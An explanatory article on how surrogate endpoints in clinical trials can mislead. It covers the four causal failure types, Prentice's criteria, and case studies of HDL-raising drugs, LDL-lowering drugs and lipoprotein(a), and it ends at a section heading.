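# Causal mechanisms by which surrogate endpoints mislead

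## Surrogate endpoints and the four ways they fail

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses to judge a treatment in place of the clinical outcome, which is how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and tumour shrinkage for length of life. Both definitions follow the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health. The group also grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A surrogate is validated if clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit, and such an effect can support approval of a drug without further studies of the benefit itself. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but not enough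 clinical data to be validated. A drug that improves one can win accelerated approval, after which the FDA has required trials to confirm the benefit. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

A treatment may improve a surrogate endpoint without helping patients, or while harming them. It may also help patients without changing the surrogate. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) sorts the causes of these mismatches into four types. The subject had become urgent because a trial first reported in 1989 had found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats tripled the death rate (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, 2020).

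### Why trials use surrogates

Clinical outcomes take a long time to occur and are rare in most trials. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients with some condition die within a year, and a new drug would prevent a quarter of those deaths. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, we would expect 20 deaths in the control group and 15 in the treated group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The investigators would have to recruit many thousands of people or wait many years. But they can measure blood pressure in all 2,000 patients, and a drug that lowers it may do so within weeks.

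Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, says the main reason to use a surrogate is that trials can be smaller and shorter, and therefore cheaper, and that the saving sometimes decides whether a trial can happen at all. The true endpoint may also be unpleasant or expensive to measure. DeMets and colleagues add that outcomes such as survival reflect many influences besides the treatment, which dilutes the effect a trial has to detect. A trial that measures the true endpoint can therefore need many more patients. According to Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, the confirmatory trial to determine which of two clot-dissolving drugs saved more lives in the month after a heart attack enrolled 15,000 patients.

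### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a sentence the field still repeats. Yet Fleming and Powers report that clinical researchers usually justify a surrogate by its strong correlation with the outcome. For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than patients whose tumours do not, so many oncologists inferred that a drug that shrinks more tumours will lengthen more lives. That inference may be wrong, because although the shrinkage may have lengthened those lives, it may instead have only identified the patients with stronger immune systems, who would have lived longer on any drug or none.

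Fleming and Powers describe a trial in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease that compared a high dose of epoetin, a drug that stimulates the production of red cells, with the standard dose. The surrogate was hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. In both groups, a hematocrit ten points higher was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, with 38 more patients affected. A doctor who relied on the correlation would therefore have chosen the worse dose.

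What more does a surrogate need? Prentice, a biostatistician in Seattle, had proposed an answer seven years before the four causes appeared in print. By his definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. He chose this yes-or-no link deliberately, since a rule that also tied the size of one effect to the size of the other would be much harder to apply. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the clinical outcome. The slides of DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, reduce Prentice's criteria to two conditions:

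- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): for a patient whose surrogate value is known, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

Correlation with the outcome meets only the condition that a surrogate be informative. The surrogate must also "capture" the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome, including harms, which is a harder condition to meet.

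Prentice worked through an example that shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For this to work, screened and unscreened women without an advanced diagnosis must have the same death rate from breast cancer, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to leave out only cancers that seldom kill. Screened and unscreened women with an advanced diagnosis must also have the same death rate as each other, so the definition must be strict enough that screening no longer makes a difference once a woman meets it. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement therefore makes the second harder to meet.

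The criteria also tie a surrogate to particular treatments. A series of blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial comparing drugs for high blood pressure. Prentice thought the same readings were unlikely to work in a trial comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs, which can change the risk of heart disease by another route. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates as a whole. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large American prevention study, the intervention led to important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not to the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggested one possible reason, which is that lowering a risk factor takes years to have an effect and may never fully undo the harm from earlier exposure.

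A researcher arguing from biology that a surrogate meets the capture condition would need to know the main ways the disease harms patients, how well the surrogate reflects the treatment's effect on them, and everything else the treatment does to the body. Fleming and Powers think researchers can rarely know all of this. The four causes of failure are ways a surrogate can mislead when some of that knowledge is missing.

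### The four diagrams

Fleming and DeMets drew a diagram for each cause of failure and labeled the diagrams A to D. The disease is on the left, the clinical outcome is on the right, and time runs from left to right. Arrows show causal effects, and a chain of arrows that leads to the outcome is a causal pathway.

**In Failure A, the surrogate is not on the causal pathway of the disease.** The disease affects the surrogate and the clinical outcome separately, and the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. A treatment can therefore change the surrogate without changing the outcome.

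Fleming and Powers illustrate this with HIV. Pregnant women with few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, are more likely to pass HIV to their babies. The amount of virus in the mother's blood causes both the low count and the transmission. Interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, can raise the count, but giving it late in pregnancy would not change the baby's risk. Two blood markers of cancer, prostate-specific antigen and carcinoembryonic antigen, probably belong here too, because the mass of tumour, rather than the markers, causes symptoms and death. Both markers remain useful for diagnosis and prognosis, which require only correlation.

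**Failure B: the disease acts through several pathways, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.** Here the surrogate does lie on a causal pathway from the disease to the outcome, but other pathways bypass it and continue despite treatment. Patients may benefit, but less than the change in the surrogate suggests, and if the other pathways cause most of the harm, the benefit may be too small to notice.

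**In failure C, the treatment works through a pathway that the surrogate does not register.** The disease has several routes to the outcome, and the treatment blocks one that bypasses the surrogate. The diagram also covers a surrogate that lies on the blocked route but is too insensitive to show the effect. The error runs in the opposite direction from the previous failure, because the surrogate barely changes even though patients benefit. A company that trusted the surrogate would abandon a drug that works.

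Checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system, may be an example. Investigators often judge them by the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or by progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 randomised trials in which the drugs' effect on overall survival correlated only modestly with their effect on tumour shrinkage (0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and on progression-free survival (0.42). The intervals around both numbers are very wide (0.04 to 0.81 for progression-free survival), so the true relation could be anywhere from almost none to fairly close. DeMets and colleagues favour the explanation that these early measurements miss effects on the tumour that unfold over a longer time.

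A single trial result can illustrate both failure B and failure C, as a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines shows. Compared with a control injection, one vaccine cut cases by 85% and its rival by 58%, yet the weaker vaccine produced the stronger antibody response to two proteins regarded as leading markers of protection. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the better vaccine contained additional bacterial proteins, which raised immune responses that the two markers did not measure. On this explanation, the weaker vaccine is an example of failure B, because it acted strongly on one pathway and too little on the others, and the better vaccine is an example of failure C, because the markers missed part of its effect. They add that the antibodies from one vaccine may simply have lasted longer.

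**Failure D: the treatment also affects the outcome by a mechanism independent of the disease.** The treatment may change the surrogate, and the surrogate may change the outcome, as intended. But the treatment also has an off-target effect on the outcome without going through the surrogate, and this effect can outweigh the benefit. Fleming and Powers put the epoetin trial in this category because the high dose increased the risk of blood clots, which a hematocrit reading does not detect. They explain rosiglitazone the same way. This diabetes drug lowered the standard measure of long-term blood sugar, but later trials linked it to more heart disease and death.

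Surrogates are attractive because they allow smaller, shorter trials, but these trials make failure D harder to catch because they expose fewer people to the drug for less time. Fleming and Powers argue that doctors should therefore expect more safety problems to emerge after approval when the approval was based on a surrogate.

### The ideal case, and what can still go wrong

Fleming and DeMets include another diagram alongside the four, in which the only path to the clinical outcome runs from the disease through the surrogate. The treatment acts on the disease upstream of the surrogate, so its entire effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The caption describes this as the setting with the "greatest potential" for a valid surrogate, but two errors are still possible.

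One problem is noisy measurement. If a patient's reading swings by 15 points from day to day, a small trial can easily miss a true average fall of 10. Enrolling more patients overcomes random noise but not the problem of missing readings, which becomes serious when the measurement requires, for example, repeated biopsies. Prentice warned that if patients in one group miss more measurements than patients in the other, a simple comparison of the surrogate can no longer be used to judge the treatment's effect on the outcome.

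The other error is to rely on a surrogate effect that is real but too small or too brief to matter. The clot-dissolving drugs mentioned earlier may be an example. Reteplase restored full blood flow in the blocked artery more often than the older alteplase (in 51% of patients against 37% after an hour, and 60% against 45% after ninety minutes). But in the trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% died within 30 days on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase, a difference well within the range of chance. Fleming and Powers went back to the earlier blood-flow results and found that reteplase had been behind at thirty minutes, 27% to 39%. Perhaps the first half hour matters more than the second. Nobody knew beforehand how much blood flow a patient needs to survive, or for how long.

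Timing can also make a beneficial treatment look harmful. DeMets cites a trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes, which used the number of tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels as a surrogate for loss of sight. Early on, the surrogate trended against tight control. Over longer follow-up, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery.

### The four failures as arithmetic

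A simple equation puts the four diagrams on a common footing:

effect on outcome = b × (effect on surrogate) + g

Here b is the surrogate's causal influence on the outcome, meaning how much the outcome changes when something moves the surrogate by one point and alters nothing else. The direct effect, g, is the part of the treatment's effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. The equation assumes that b is the same for every patient and at every level of the surrogate. Biology often violates that assumption, for example when an effect is too small to matter, but the equation is good enough to distinguish the failures.

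In an invented example, observational data suggest that a 10-point fall in a surrogate goes with 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, or half a death per point. The developers of a new drug hope for the same 5 fewer deaths. In the table, a minus sign means a fall in the surrogate or fewer deaths.

| Case | b, deaths per 1,000 per point | Change in surrogate | g, deaths per 1,000 | Net change in deaths per 1,000 |
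|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Failure A | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure B | 0.1 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Failure C | any value | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Failure D | 0.5 | −10 | +8 | +3 |

Under A, the surrogate itself has no effect on deaths (b is zero), so the drug prevents none. Under B, most of the observed association comes from other pathways that the drug does not affect, so the same 10-point fall prevents 1 death instead of the 5 the developers expected. Under C, the surrogate does not change, but the drug prevents 5 deaths through a pathway that the surrogate does not capture. Under D, the change in the surrogate prevents 5 deaths, as the developers hoped, but the drug causes 8 others, for a net increase of 3.

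A and B are therefore mistakes about b. The observational figure of half a death per point combines the surrogate's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it, and the developers attributed all of it to the surrogate. C and D are mistakes about g, which the developers assumed was zero. Prentice's capture condition requires more than g = 0, since it is not met under A even though g is zero there. If two patients have the same surrogate reading, but one reached it only because the drug lowered the number, that patient's disease is worse than the reading implies. Knowing who took the drug therefore improves the prediction of who will die.

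The equation also limits the possible explanations for a bad result. If a drug improves the surrogate but deaths rise, failures A and B can't fully explain it, because neither diagram contains a harmful arrow. Either g is harmful or the surrogate affects deaths in the opposite direction from what everyone believed. A flat result is far less informative. A 10-point fall in the surrogate with no net change in deaths is equally consistent with failure A and with a version of failure D in which the drug prevents 5 deaths and causes 5. One trial can't distinguish between them because it gives only one equation for two unknowns, b and g.

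Explanations of real failures therefore tend to be hedged. Fleming and Powers call off-target effects only the "likely" reason for the deaths on the heart rhythm drugs, although they add that surrogates have failed in this way in numerous other cases. A more recent article on cancer trials, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022), is more sceptical. When a treatment clears more tumours but patients live no longer, oncologists tend to look for a biological reason, such as the drug acting differently on the original tumour and on metastases. The article calls such explanations "speculative as well as unnecessary", because direct effects, prognostic differences between patients, and changes of treatment that doctors make after seeing the surrogate are enough to produce the mismatch. The last of these does not have its own diagram among the four. Distinguishing b from g requires evidence from outside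 the trial, such as from other drugs that change the same surrogate by a different mechanism, or from people who have had a high or low level of it since birth.

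## HDL cholesterol: a marker that does not drive the disease

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels in particles of fat and protein. Doctors routinely measure the cholesterol in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, where it builds up as plaque and can lead to a heart attack. HDL particles can pick cholesterol up from the artery wall and carry it to the liver, which is why HDL cholesterol is called "good cholesterol". Several companies developed drugs to raise HDL cholesterol, and some of the drugs more than doubled it. The results make HDL one of the best-documented cases of failure A, in which the surrogate is not on the causal pathway of the disease.

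### Why people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks

In the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, HDL cholesterol predicted coronary heart disease better than LDL cholesterol did. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) combined data from large cohorts, in which an HDL level 15 mg/dL higher was associated with 30% lower odds of a heart attack. A difference of that size between two people is not unusual, since many adults have levels between 40 and 60 mg/dL.

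A shared cause can link low HDL cholesterol to heart disease even if HDL has no effect on the disease. The most likely candidate is insulin resistance, which often comes with abdominal obesity. It makes the liver release more particles rich in triglycerides, another blood fat, and these particles promote plaque in the arteries. They also exchange fats with HDL particles, which lose cholesterol, take on triglycerides and then leave the blood sooner, so HDL cholesterol falls.

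Suppose that half of 1,000 people are insulin resistant, and that 10% of the insulin-resistant people and 5% of the others will have a heart attack, regardless of their HDL. Suppose also that 80% of the insulin-resistant people have low HDL, against 20% of the others. The low-HDL group then contains 400 insulin-resistant people and 100 others, who have 45 heart attacks (9%). The high-HDL group contains 100 insulin-resistant people and 400 others, who have 30 heart attacks (6%). In this invented population, the high-HDL group has a third fewer heart attacks because fewer of its members are insulin resistant, not because HDL prevents them.

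Researchers can try to remove the shared cause by comparing people with the same weight, blood pressure and triglycerides, but this helps less than it seems to. The review *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* notes that some of these measurements vary more than others. Triglycerides change from meal to meal, so one reading is a poor guide to a person's usual level, while HDL is steadier. In a statistical model that contains both, some of the harm that triglycerides do will therefore appear to be an effect of HDL. HDL also shares genetic influences with these other risk factors. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, examined 202 gene variants with firm links to HDL and found that 47% also affect triglycerides and 31% affect body mass, diabetes or blood pressure.

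### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization uses inherited gene variants as a natural experiment to test whether a marker causes a disease. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene by chance, much as a trial assigns participants to groups at random. The child's later diet and illnesses can't change which copies were inherited. Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL in four steps.

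1. **Find a variant that changes the marker.** About 2.6% of people carry a variant that weakens endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had HDL cholesterol about 5 mg/dL higher than other people, with similar LDL, triglycerides, blood pressure and weight.
2. **Predict the effect on the disease.** If the observational link is causal, 5 mg/dL more HDL should lower the odds of a heart attack by 13%. This is an odds ratio of 0.87, where 1 means no difference.
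3. **Compare carriers with non-carriers.** The researchers had data on 20,913 people who had suffered a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. The odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11.
4. **Divide the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the marker.** The answer estimates how much one unit of the marker changes the risk, which is the b of the earlier equation.

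The method assumes that the variant affects the marker, that it is not associated with confounders such as smoking or ancestry, and that it affects the disease only through the marker. In the equation, the variant is the treatment, and the third assumption sets its direct effect, g, to zero, which lets researchers solve for b. They can check the first assumption directly and the second in part. The third is the weak point because many genes have several effects, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For six of the fifteen HDL genes that Voight and colleagues examined, variants that raised HDL were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six genes also affected LDL or triglycerides, so the researchers relied on the lipase variant.

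The predicted 0.87 lay just outside the confidence interval for the lipase variant, so the result was evidence against a causal role for HDL, though not by a wide margin. A second test combined 14 common variants that seemed to affect HDL alone. Based on observational data, a one standard deviation increase in HDL should have given an odds ratio of 0.62, but the genetic estimate was 0.93 (interval 0.68 to 1.26). This test ruled out the full observational effect but not a smaller, still sizeable one. Voight and colleagues also ran the method on LDL to check that it could detect a real cause. A one standard deviation increase in LDL was associated with an odds ratio of 1.54 in observational data and 2.13 in the genetic data.

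In a later, larger sample with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease, Thomas and colleagues found that the same lipase variant did appear protective, with an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95). This interval includes the 0.87 expected under the HDL hypothesis. The variant may also be less specific to HDL than it looked in 2012, since *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links it to higher triglycerides. Higher triglycerides would tend to hide a benefit of HDL rather than create the appearance of one.

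The 2012 conclusion was probably wrong about the lipase variant. But Thomas and colleagues also looked at variants in two other genes, *LCAT* and *LIPC*, that raise HDL by different routes, and found that higher HDL went with *more* coronary disease (an odds ratio of 1.28 per standard deviation for each). If the quantity of HDL cholesterol protected arteries, all these variants should lower the risk. It seems more likely that some of the processes that change HDL also affect arteries, for better or worse, and that we can't tell from the HDL reading which process is at work. Even genetic evidence of a cause does not guarantee that a drug will help. The genetic evidence for lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, looked strong, but the first outcomes trial of a drug targeting it failed, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials*.

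### The drugs that raised HDL

Most of the drugs block cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol, and blocking it strongly enough also lowers LDL cholesterol. Support for the approach came from studies in rabbits, in which CETP inhibitors slowed plaque growth, and from people born without working CETP, who have very high HDL cholesterol.

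Torcetrapib reached a large trial first. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes that trial, ILLUMINATE, in which 15,067 patients took a statin with or without torcetrapib. The drug raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, which should both have helped. Instead, the hazard ratio (the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group) was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events and 1.58 for death from any cause. The investigators stopped the trial in December 2006, when patients had been in it for a median of 550 days.

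Trials of similar or greater size tested three more CETP inhibitors, and two trials tested niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL or non-HDL cholesterol | Hazard ratio for the main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | LDL −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +31 to 40% (placebo +4 to 11%) | little change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
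| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +133% | LDL −31% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | non-HDL −18% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Niacin, AIM-HIGH | 3,414 | +25% (placebo +10%) | LDL −12% | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
| Niacin with laropiprant, HPS2-THRIVE | 25,673 | +6 mg/dL | LDL −10 mg/dL | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |

Of the two niacin trials, HPS2-THRIVE provides stronger evidence against a protective effect of HDL. In AIM-HIGH, the control group's HDL rose too, so after two years the groups differed by only about 4 mg/dL. If the observational association were causal, that gap would prevent roughly 9% of heart attacks, an effect well inside the trial's confidence interval. AIM-HIGH is therefore weak evidence on whether HDL matters. HPS2-THRIVE, which combined niacin with laropiprant to reduce flushing, was much larger. By the same association, its 6 mg/dL gap would have reduced events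 by about 13%, even without any benefit from lower LDL. Its confidence interval excludes a reduction that large. Niacin also caused more diabetes, bleeding and infections, so only a clear benefit could have justified its use. Voight and colleagues note that hormone replacement therapy also raised HDL without reducing heart attacks.

### What the other drugs reveal about torcetrapib

The ILLUMINATE trial alone could not distinguish between two explanations of its result. Perhaps raising HDL protects the heart, but torcetrapib was toxic through some effect unrelated to HDL, and this harm outweighed the protection (failure D). Or perhaps raising HDL does nothing (failure A), so there was no benefit to offset the toxicity.

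There was good evidence that torcetrapib was toxic. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium, and patients' sodium rose and their potassium fell. In a post hoc analysis, Barter and colleagues found that deaths were more common among torcetrapib patients whose potassium had fallen by more than the median. The drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which do not make CETP, so at least that effect can't come from blocking CETP. Barter and colleagues still described the mechanism of the harm as unknown and did not rule out that CETP inhibition itself was harmful.

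Dalcetrapib provided a cleaner test. It raised systolic pressure by only 0.6 mm Hg and hardly changed LDL, so higher HDL was nearly the only difference between the treated and placebo groups. HDL rose by about 11 mg/dL more with treatment than on placebo. If the observational link were causal, that increase should have reduced events by about a quarter. Instead, treated patients had slightly more events, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction greater than 7%. Because g was close to zero and the surrogate changed substantially, the lack of a reduction in events means that b is also close to zero. Evacetrapib gave a similar result. It more than doubled HDL, but *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports events in 12.9% of treated patients and 12.8% of those on placebo.

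Torcetrapib then looks like a case of both failures at once, with an HDL rise that did nothing and an off-target effect that killed patients. The comparison assumes that the drugs produce similar HDL particles, which may not be quite true because dalcetrapib blocks CETP more weakly. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review, reaches a similar view of HDL by another argument. If torcetrapib's changes in HDL and LDL had been as protective as the observational data implied, they should have prevented most of the deaths, so the hidden toxicity would have had to cancel that benefit and then add the observed harm. The review adds up percentages too crudely to give a real estimate, but it is right that the more protection one attributes to HDL, the more toxic torcetrapib must have been to produce the observed harm.

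Some findings in the torcetrapib trials seemed to show a benefit from raising HDL. Daniel Rader, a lipid researcher, called it "tantalizing" that the ILLUMINATE patients whose HDL rose most on the drug had fewer major events. In ILLUSTRATE, an imaging trial, plaque shrank more in the quarter of patients with the largest HDL increases. Neither finding is a randomised comparison, so the patients whose HDL rose most may have been healthier to begin with or may have taken their pills more faithfully. The link between hematocrit and survival in the epoetin trial was misleading in the same way.

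### Why anacetrapib worked a little

REVEAL is the exception. The trial followed 30,449 patients, all already taking a statin, for about four years. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*, by Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues, reports that a major coronary event occurred in 10.8% of patients on anacetrapib and 11.8% on placebo. At first sight this is a success for raising HDL, which was 43 mg/dL higher on the drug.

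But anacetrapib also lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL. Non-HDL cholesterol is total cholesterol minus HDL, so it includes LDL and the triglyceride-rich particles. It is a safer measure here than LDL because some common LDL tests overstate the fall under CETP inhibitors. The size of the benefit shows that the fall in non-HDL cholesterol was responsible, rather than the rise in HDL. Kausik Ray, a lipid specialist at Imperial College London whom Campbell interviewed, gives the usual rule from LDL trials that a 38 mg/dL reduction cuts events by 22%. By that rule, a 17 mg/dL reduction should cut events by about 10%, and REVEAL found 9%. If the extra 43 mg/dL of HDL had worked as the observational link suggests, it should have cut events by more than 60%. Extending the link that far is doubtful because few people have HDL levels so high, but even a small fraction of that effect would have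 shown up on top of the 10%.

ACCELERATE is hard to reconcile with this account because evacetrapib lowered LDL by 31% but showed no clinical benefit. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* suggests that the trial was too short. The investigators stopped ACCELERATE after a median of 791 days, before the benefit of anacetrapib emerged in REVEAL, which ran for 1,497 days. The lower end of the ACCELERATE confidence interval is also 0.91, the same as the REVEAL estimate, so the two results are not clearly inconsistent. The LDL tests may also have overstated the fall in LDL. None of these explanations supports a protective role for HDL, which rose more in ACCELERATE than in any of the other trials.

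Researchers have since recast CETP inhibitors as drugs for lowering LDL, and raising HDL is no longer the main argument for them. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) covers a cardiology talk whose speaker recommended CETP inhibition for high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL goals.

### The reply that function matters, not quantity

Defenders of HDL argue that the drugs changed the wrong property. An HDL reading measures how much cholesterol the particles contain at one moment, not how much they remove from the artery wall. A drug that stops cholesterol from leaving HDL could therefore raise the reading without making the particles collect any more. These defenders favor measuring cholesterol efflux capacity, which is how much cholesterol a patient's serum draws out of immune cells loaded with it in a laboratory. Patients with low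 efflux capacity have more heart disease.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that weaker endothelial lipase makes HDL better at accepting cholesterol, while the *LCAT* and *LIPC* variants fill the particles with cholesterol without speeding its removal. This would explain why their genetic results differ by gene. One of the three, Alan Tall, is a consultant to CSL, which developed a drug based on the same theory. According to Rader, HDL from patients treated with torcetrapib did draw cholesterol out of cells in the laboratory, which fits poorly with the theory.

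Efflux capacity is only a candidate surrogate, and its correlation with heart disease could also come from a shared cause, a problem Voight and colleagues raised in 2012. The most direct test so far is AEGIS-II, a trial of CSL's drug CSL112, which increases efflux capacity. The drug is apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein in HDL, purified from donated plasma. In *Apolipoprotein A1 Infusions and Cardiovascular Outcomes after Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Gibson, Duffy and colleagues (2024) report giving four weekly infusions of CSL112 or placebo to 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack. Over 90 days, 4.8% of the patients on CSL112 and 5.2% of those on placebo had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (0.81 to 1.05), so the trial missed its goal.

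The function hypothesis still has some support. *ApoA-I infusions and burden of ischemic events after acute myocardial infarction* counts every event in AEGIS-II instead of only each patient's first, and in one version of the count the treated patients had 14% fewer events over a year. The investigators planned this analysis in advance, but as exploratory. Because the trial missed its main endpoint, the favourable result justifies another trial but not use of the drug. Four infusions may also be too few to undo decades of plaque. The hypothesis therefore remains open, but it has yet to produce a treatment that clearly prevents heart attacks.

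### LDL, where the evidence agrees

The same tests gave different results for LDL cholesterol. Voight and colleagues found that nine of ten variants that raise LDL were associated with more heart attacks. The genetic effect was larger than the observational one (an odds ratio of 2.13 against 1.54), perhaps because carriers have had high LDL since birth, whereas a cohort study relies on a few readings in middle age.

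Several unrelated kinds of drug support the genetic evidence. Statins slow the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks its absorption from the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors protect the receptors that clear LDL from the blood. All of these reduce cardiovascular events, and Ray counts five pathways for which this is true. Each drug has its own side effects and so its own g. The drugs all lower LDL, and it would be a strange coincidence if their benefit came from five unrelated direct effects instead.

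In November 2025, Deena Beasley of Reuters reported that evolocumab, a PCSK9 inhibitor, cut major events by 25% in a trial of more than 12,000 at-risk people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. A year later, the first outcomes trial of inclisiran, an injection that stops the liver from making PCSK9, found that the drug reduced major events in 16,124 patients with diseased arteries, according to HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026). Novartis, which sells the drug, has not yet released the hazard ratio. In August 2026, before the inclisiran result, Novartis (2026) announced that the FDA had added a statement to the drug's label that lowering LDL reduces the risk of major cardiovascular events. The FDA based the statement on trials of statins and PCSK9 antibodies.

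A drug's effect on LDL still doesn't show what else the drug does. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but more patients died. If we know b, we can predict the benefit of lowering LDL, but g, the effect of the drug's other actions, is unknown for every new molecule. One such molecule is enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, which the FDA approved in July 2026 because it lowered LDL by more than half. Enlicitide blocks the same protein as the antibodies that already prevent heart attacks, so harm from blocking that protein is unlikely. Only enlicitide's own outcomes trial can rule out harm specific to the new molecule.

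## Lipoprotein(a): a genetic risk factor whose lowering did not prevent heart attacks

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle that resembles LDL but has an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), attached. About one person in five has a high level, and people with high levels have more heart attacks. The genetic evidence that Lp(a) helps to cause heart attacks was much stronger than the genetic evidence for HDL ever was. Yet in November 2026, investigators reported that patients on the first drug designed to lower Lp(a) had as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on placebo. Most of the explanations cardiologists have proposed concern when the treatment began, how long it lasted, how strong it was, or what other drugs the patients were taking, and none of these fits neatly into the four failures.

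### Why Lp(a) looked like a cause

A person's Lp(a) level depends mainly on genes, and diet and exercise barely change it, according to *Lp(a)-Studie enttäuscht* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw. One reading is therefore a fair guide to a person's level since childhood, unlike a triglyceride reading.

High Lp(a) predicts cardiovascular events even in patients already treated for heart disease. In April 2026, SCAI (2026), a society of heart specialists, announced an analysis of more than 20,000 patients from three NIH studies in which high Lp(a) was associated with a higher remaining risk of these events. A shared cause could explain this association, as it did for HDL. But *ALPACA Trial* (2025), a report on a newer Lp(a) drug, cites Mendelian randomization studies, which use inherited variants as a natural experiment, that also link high Lp(a) to diseased arteries,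 narrowing of the aortic valve and death from any cause.

The main objection to the HDL studies is that many HDL variants also change other blood fats. The genetic studies of Lp(a) were less open to this objection because the most important variants are in *LPA*, the gene that encodes apolipoprotein(a). These variants have few obvious ways to affect the heart except through the Lp(a) particle.

Laboratory work suggested how Lp(a) could cause heart attacks. Lp(a) particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, as LDL particles do. They also carry oxidised phospholipids, damaged fats that promote inflammation.

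Nobody had yet tested whether lowering Lp(a) helps, because the existing drugs could not lower it by much. Statins hardly change it and may raise it slightly, while PCSK9 inhibitors lower it by 20 to 30%, according to the review *Features of Lipid Disorders in Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome*. Some cardiologists thought that this modest fall had contributed to the benefit of earlier drugs. In a conversation published by The Hospitalist, one of them reasoned that if a reduction of 25 to 30% was useful, a reduction of 80% should be very useful. But the earlier drugs also lowered LDL sharply, so it is hard to credit any of their benefit to Lp(a). Daniel Rader was more careful, calling the effect of Lp(a) lowering on cardiovascular events "one of the biggest questions in cardiovascular medicine", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *ALPACA* (2025).

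### How pelacarsen lowers Lp(a)

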